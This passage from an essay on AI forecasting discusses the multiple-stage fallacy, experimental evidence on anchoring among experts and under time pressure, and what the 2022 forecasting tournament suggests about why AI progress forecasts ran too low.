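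Their other answers support this. The superforecasters asked whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists gave a 20.5% chance that he will by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. With superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave about 20% and 60% for the same years. The direct forecast was therefore about the same as the model's for 2050 and higher for 2100. A general tendency to underestimate the probability of the whole would have lowered these direct forecasts too.

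The direct answers also weren't very consistent. Experts gave transformative AI by 2070 a 16% chance, but when asked in the same survey about growth of more than 15% in a year by 2100, without the label "transformative AI", they gave only 10%. These are the same event under the survey's definition, and the second question allowed 30 more years, so its probability should have been at least as high. This inconsistency makes the direct answers a poor standard for judging a model.

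The organisers could separate the remaining explanations by asking forecasters how likely transformative AI would be by 2070 if enough computing became affordable in 2050. Forecasters who disbelieve the model should give a low probability. If a forecaster gives a high probability and expects the computing to be affordable, but still thinks transformative AI by 2070 is very unlikely, their estimates are inconsistent.

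### Multiplying probabilities

Breaking a forecast into parts can also make the final probability too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities to get a tiny one. People may be reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, overlook routes that skip a stage, or forget that success at one stage makes the next more likely.

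The last mistake is easiest to see with two stages. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will spend $1 trillion on AI, and a 25% chance that someone will build human-level AI. If the money is spent, she raises the second probability to 40%, so the chance of both is 50% × 40%, or 20%. If she forgets to raise it, she gets 12.5%. The probability of any two events A and B is

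P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A) = P(B) · P(A given B)

so she could equally start with human-level AI, and would then need an 80% chance that the money had been spent if someone built it. The correct answer is the same either way, but she has to make a different conditional judgement, and she may find one much easier than the other.

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether AI might take power from humans multiplies six probabilities and arrives at about 5%. He answers part of the objection by making each probability conditional on the earlier stages. This removes the error in the example if the forecaster really imagines that the earlier stages have happened. It doesn't account for routes that aren't on the list. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

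Comparing the product of the stages' probabilities with a direct forecast of the outcome is a useful check, but a difference doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In Maya Bar-Hillel's experiment with marbles, multiplying gave the right answer, and people's intuitive estimates for the whole run of draws were too high. If the stages are badly chosen, the direct forecast may be more accurate.

### A test on AI forecasters

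No study seems to have randomised the order in which AI forecasters consider hardware, spending and algorithms, so the evidence that order affects their forecasts is indirect. It comes from arithmetic puzzles, court cases and audits.

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the order matters. The organisers would give every forecaster the same background on all three factors, then ask half to forecast algorithmic efficiency before spending and the other half to forecast spending first. Everyone would also estimate the combined growth without calculating it, and the organisers would later multiply each person's forecasts of the factors. If these products differed between the groups, the order would have changed the forecasts of individual factors. If only the estimates of combined growth differed, the order would have changed how people combined the factors.

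The main difficulty is finding enough forecasters. If the effect were as large as the one Hauser and colleagues found for 8! (about 0.4 standard deviations), the experiment would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Only about 32 superforecasters answered the tournament's questions on these factors, and splitting them into two groups would have given less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

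## Whether expertise or more time protects forecasters

Anchoring should weaken with time to work through the numbers if forecasters anchor because they are rushed, and with expertise if they anchor because they don't know the subject. Psychologists have tested both ideas, though mostly with questions about rivers, house prices and prison sentences rather than AI.

### How far an anchor moves people

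Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed the usual measure of anchoring in 1995. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities without any anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates then served as low and high anchors for other people, who said whether the true value was higher or lower than the anchor before giving an estimate of their own. The anchoring index is

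(median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, anchors of 10 and 65 led to estimates of 25 and 45, which gives an index of (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions had a mean index of 0.49, so the estimates were about half as far apart as the anchors.

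The index needs adapting for compounding quantities. Suppose two groups see starting revenues of $3.6 billion and $5.4 billion, and everyone expects revenue to triple. Their forecasts are $10.8 billion and $16.2 billion, which gives an index of 3 although everyone has multiplied correctly. Calculating the index from the logarithms of all four numbers gives 1.

Anchoring has held up well in replications. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions in a project with 36 samples and more than 6,000 participants. They told each person a true fact, such as that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet or that it is lower than 45,500 feet. The last column of the table applies the index to the average estimates.

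| Question | Low anchor | High anchor | Average, low anchor | Average, high anchor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

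Some of this influence may be sensible. A person who hears that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet could suppose that nobody would mention such a number unless it was fairly close. The effect was smallest for the distance between the two cities, perhaps because Americans know that distance better.

In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results from the anchoring literature. High and low anchors moved estimates apart by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, and the effect was still large after they corrected for publication bias. It was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or measured something other than the quantity being estimated. A current benchmark score isn't random and measures the same quantity as the forecast, so AI forecasters usually face the kind of anchor that moves people most.

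### Estate agents, judges and doctors

In 1987 Northcraft and Neale had estate agents value a house. The agents received identical ten-page booklets, except that the listing price was $65,900 for some and $83,900 for others. Their average valuations were about $67,800 and $75,200, an anchoring index of 0.41 (the gap between valuations divided by the gap between listing prices). Business students with no experience of property had an index of 0.48. The agents did only slightly better, and there were only about twenty of them, too few to tell whether the difference was real. A listing price is also some evidence of a house's value, since the seller presumably chose it for a reason.

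Experienced judges are also influenced by anchors. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience read about a rape case. A computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, a gap about 0.36 times the difference between the two demands. Inexperienced law students were influenced to a similar degree. In a later experiment by the same researchers, 52 legal professionals rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The dice were loaded to give 3 or 9 months, and the average sentences were about 5.3 and 7.8 months. This is the clearest evidence that experts can anchor on an irrelevant number, because a dice roll is obviously not legal advice. Both experiments used practice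 cases, so the judges may have taken less care than they would in court.

Doctors are also prone to anchoring, but it doesn't always affect what they do. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found large anchoring effects when doctors judged a medical risk, but doctors given high and low anchors chose the same treatments. Making doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the anchoring, whereas having to justify a judgement had reduced order effects among auditors.

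### Economists and energy experts

Estimating a risk or a sentence differs from forecasting a series, which professional economists do every month. Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, modelled the economists' average forecast as

F = λE + (1 − λ)A

where E is an unbiased forecast, A is the average of recent months and λ is the weight the economists give to the unbiased forecast. Suppose the best forecast is 200,000 new jobs, the recent average is 100,000 and λ is 0.8. The economists then forecast 180,000, and anyone who knows λ can predict that they will be 20,000 too low. Campbell and Sharpe found that forecasts of monthly American figures did lean towards past values. Bond yields reacted only to the part of the surprise that nobody could have predicted this way, so traders had apparently allowed for the lean.

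In *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, Hess and Orbe (2013) disputed the claim that economists anchor their forecasts on past figures. They found that correcting the forecasts for the supposed anchoring didn't make them more accurate, as it should have if the bias were real. They argued that economists use plenty of information besides past figures, and that this shows up as anchoring in the test. A similar problem would affect attempts to detect anchoring in AI forecasts by comparing them with last year's scores.

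Energy technologies are closer to AI because their costs have often fallen by a steady percentage. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts with the costs observed in 2019. Simple statistical models did better than experts, but both underestimated progress on almost every technology. Anchoring is a psychological bias, so it can't explain the models' errors. It may explain why the experts' errors were larger, but the experts may also have ignored a useful trend.

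### Why experts sometimes anchor less

In the experiments above, experts differ from novices in age, training and much else. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes two preregistered experiments that avoid this problem by training some participants before a perceptual estimation task. The trained participants anchored less than the novices.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, likewise found smaller anchoring effects among those who felt they knew more about the subject. The experiment did not assign participants their level of knowledge, so this result is only a correlation. The preprint *50 Years of Anchoring* reports similar findings from the same number of participants. It probably describes the same study, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

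These results are consistent with the findings on judges. A person who has practised a perceptual task knows roughly what the right answer looks like. A judge knows the law, but no one ever tells her that the correct sentence was 19 months, so even after fifteen years of experience, her range of acceptable sentences may be nearly as wide as a student's.

An AI researcher who works on programming benchmarks sees new scores every few weeks and can check her expectations against them. But she has never seen high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrive, so her expertise protects her much less from bias when she forecasts its date. Even on benchmarks, knowing today's score helps less with longer forecasts, which depend more on the growth rate.

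The existing AI forecasts don't show how much expertise helps. In the 2022 tournament, the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI benchmarks, as one would expect if knowledge reduced anchoring. But they did worse on climate technology, so they may have done better on AI only because they were more optimistic about technology.

### What the theories predict about time

More time should reduce anchoring under some of the four leading explanations in the table, but not under others. Only the insufficient-adjustment theory directly predicts the effect of more time. The other entries in the last column are what the other theories seem to imply.

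| Explanation | Why estimates stay near the anchor | What more time should do |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | People move away step by step and stop too soon | Reduce anchoring, up to a point |
| Selective accessibility | Considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it | Little, or even strengthen it |
| Scale distortion | A small anchor makes larger numbers feel too large | Reduce it once people consider other numbers |
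| Extremeness aversion | Uncertain people avoid answers that seem extreme | Help only if it makes them less uncertain |

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned the first explanation into a formula. A person takes a step, pauses to check whether the new value is plausible, and takes another step if it isn't. After t seconds she has moved

⌊t/p⌋ · s, if t < n · p

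n · s, otherwise

where p is the length of a pause, s the size of a step and n the number of steps she will take before she is satisfied. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number of steps.

Suppose a forecaster starts from a time horizon of 1 hour, adds 2 hours every 3 seconds, and is satisfied after five steps. With 7 seconds, she takes two steps and answers 5 hours. With 15 seconds, she takes all five and answers 11 hours, and she gives the same answer if she has a month. So even if this theory is right, it predicts that forecasts made in seconds will differ from those made in a minute, but not necessarily that forecasts made in an hour will differ from those made in a month. After the first minute, she will do better only if she changes her mind about what is plausible.

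In Epley and Gilovich's experiments in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, people stopped adjusting once they reached a plausible value, which supports the last part of this account. This also explains how knowledge could help, since an expert who rules out everything below 40 hours has to keep adjusting until she reaches 40.

But Mussweiler and colleagues point out that people have no reason to adjust away from an anchor that already seems plausible. They proposed a different theory, selective accessibility, in which someone who considers whether a company's revenue will exceed $100 billion thinks of reasons why it might, and these reasons then influence her own estimate. They cite an anchoring effect that was still detectable a week later. If anchoring works this way, more time to think could supply more reasons that favour the anchor. However, Röseler and colleagues think later experiments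 falsified the theory, and the results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also fit adjustment better than selective accessibility.

Scale distortion doesn't easily explain why an anchor still has an effect after people consider other values on the same scale. Someone who normally thinks 1,000 pounds a reasonable weight for a giraffe may find it too heavy after considering 15 pounds. This distortion should disappear when she considers another weight, because that resets the scale. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), people compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on the same scale before estimating any of the objects, and each anchor still influenced the estimate for its own object.

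*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), based on seven studies with 5,279 participants, proposes extremeness aversion as an additional cause of anchoring. It could affect AI forecasters too. A researcher who calculates that a score will rise from 7% to 50% in a year may write down 20% because 50% looks reckless. More time won't help her if she doesn't trust the calculation.

Epley and Gilovich argued in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) that people adjust from anchors they think of themselves and know to be wrong, but not from uncertain numbers that someone else supplies. A person asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from the freezing point of water and move down. In AI forecasting, today's benchmark record resembles water's freezing point because the forecaster usually knows it is too low for next year, even when a survey's organiser has supplied it.

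Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that paying people for accuracy made them adjust further from an anchor when they were sure which direction to adjust, but not when they were unsure. This held whether the anchor was given to them or they came up with it themselves. The result suggests that effort could help when forecasting an AI benchmark, because forecasters know the best score can only rise. But the 2025 preprint metastudy found that incentives and information about direction had little or no effect.

 

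### Experiments that limited the time

Röseler and colleagues tested the prediction about time in four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total.

In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below some number, the anchor. Half had two minutes for 30 rivers, and the rest had as long as they liked. The analysis used only the first six rivers, so that the hurried group would have time to reach them. High anchors raised estimates by 1,629 km in the hurried group and 1,507 km in the unhurried group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

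In the fourth study, 368 people answered three standard questions, including one about the top speed of a house cat. One group had seven seconds for each answer, and the other had no time limit. The first group took 4.2 seconds on average and the second took 9.9 seconds. Both groups anchored strongly, and to about the same degree.

The other two studies are weaker evidence about time because neither produced the usual anchoring effect. In one, 290 people marked distances between cities on a line, with 4 to 22 seconds for each pair, and their answers moved away from the anchors. In the other, 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter, sometimes within a second, and the anchors had no significant effect. Pooling all four studies gives a correlation of 0.02 between time pressure and anchoring, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

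This is good evidence against a large effect of haste, but the studies could have missed a moderate one. The interval for the river study includes an increase in anchoring of about a third. The fourth study also excluded 52 people who missed the seven-second limit, and those who remained in the hurried group may have found the questions easier. All four studies used anchors the experimenters supplied, while the five-second product task depends on a number people work out themselves.

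Earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases anchoring. It did in a study by Yik and colleagues (2019), listed by Röseler and colleagues, but the anchors were descriptions of feelings rather than numbers. Lieder and colleagues found that people relied more on an anchor when time was costly, in a task unlike the usual ones. Zong and Guo (2022) found no effect of time pressure on price judgements. A fourth study found that numbers flashed too briefly to notice influenced only hurried people, but this result failed to replicate. None of these studies was preregistered.

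*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* provides the best evidence that attention matters. It found that anchoring increased under cognitive load, when people had to keep something else in mind while they answered. A researcher who fills in a survey between meetings may be in a similar state. But distraction is different from a short time limit, because people can be distracted even when they have plenty of time.

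### Noise can make an anchor more powerful

Haste could also increase anchoring by making answers less consistent. In *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, Lee and Morewedge (2021) distinguish the anchoring effect from the bias that causes it and from the noise in people's judgements. When people know a quantity less precisely, they find a wider range of values plausible, so the same bias can move their answers further.

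*Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, who judged things like the number of dots in an array and the most they would pay for hotels and doughnuts. The experiments varied the size of the quantity, because people judge large quantities less precisely than small ones, and anchoring effects grew with size. If imprecise judgments are more prone to anchoring, that would explain why knowledge helps, since it narrows the range of plausible answers. The experiments didn't test haste, so the idea that hurrying has the same effect is an inference.

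The standard formula for combining two uncertain estimates shows how the mechanism could work. If σ is a forecaster's uncertainty about her own estimate and τ is how uncertain she thinks the anchor is as a guide to the answer, the anchor gets a weight of

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose a forecaster's own estimate of a future time horizon is 64 hours and the anchor is 1 hour, which is six doublings lower. Let τ, the spread of the true value around the anchor, be two doublings. If σ, the uncertainty in her own estimate, is one doubling, the anchor gets a weight of 20% and she answers about 28 hours. If hurrying raises σ to two doublings, the weight rises to 50% and she answers 8 hours. Giving the anchor some weight is reasonable if it is informative, but a number from a wheel of fortune should get none.

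Without an anchor, the same extra noise would only scatter her answers more widely around 64. The median of a large survey would stay about the same, because errors in opposite directions cancel. So haste matters much more for a single forecaster than for the median of a thousand, unless all thousand have seen the same number.

### Surveys and the 2022 tournament

No published study appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to different time limits. The closest substitute is to compare the AI Impacts surveys, which researchers fill out online, with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants worked on their forecasts for months.

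Participants in the tournament discussed the questions, wrote up their reasons and had a chance to revise their forecasts, yet they still underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks. This suggests that haste is not the main reason for low forecasts.

The tournament's superforecasters, who had months to think, also gave later long-range forecasts for human-level AI than the 2022 survey's respondents, who filled in a questionnaire. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. The superforecasters were asked when Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, and a straight line between their probabilities for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% around 2077.

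This comparison can't show that more time makes no difference, let alone that it makes forecasts worse. The survey's respondents were AI researchers, but most of the superforecasters weren't. The survey asked about HLMI, while the tournament asked about a philosopher's announcement. The tournament also rewarded accuracy and persuasion in ways the survey did not. It lasted months, but it had 172 questions, so participants may not have spent much time on each.

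Comparing people within one survey has similar problems. AI Impacts asks respondents how much they have thought about when HLMI will arrive, so researchers can compare the dates given by those who have thought about it a lot with everyone else's. But someone who expects HLMI soon has more reason to think about it, which could explain any tendency for that group to give earlier dates. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as the researchers know, have no special skill at forecasting.

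To isolate the effect of time, an organiser would have to randomly give AI researchers either a minute or an hour per question, and show a low starting figure to half of each group and a high one to the other half. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would show whether having less time makes forecasts lower or just more scattered. Comparing how far forecasts differ between the low and high starting figures in each group would show whether having less time makes people anchor more. The organiser would also have to check that the researchers given an hour used it.

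Haste may add noise to AI forecasts, but on current evidence it probably isn't the main cause of forecasts that were too low. The preregistered experiments found that time limits had little or no effect on anchoring, and forecasters who took months made the same kind of error as people in a hurry. Even after a long time, a forecaster may not notice that she has assumed the wrong growth rate or failed to foresee a new method.
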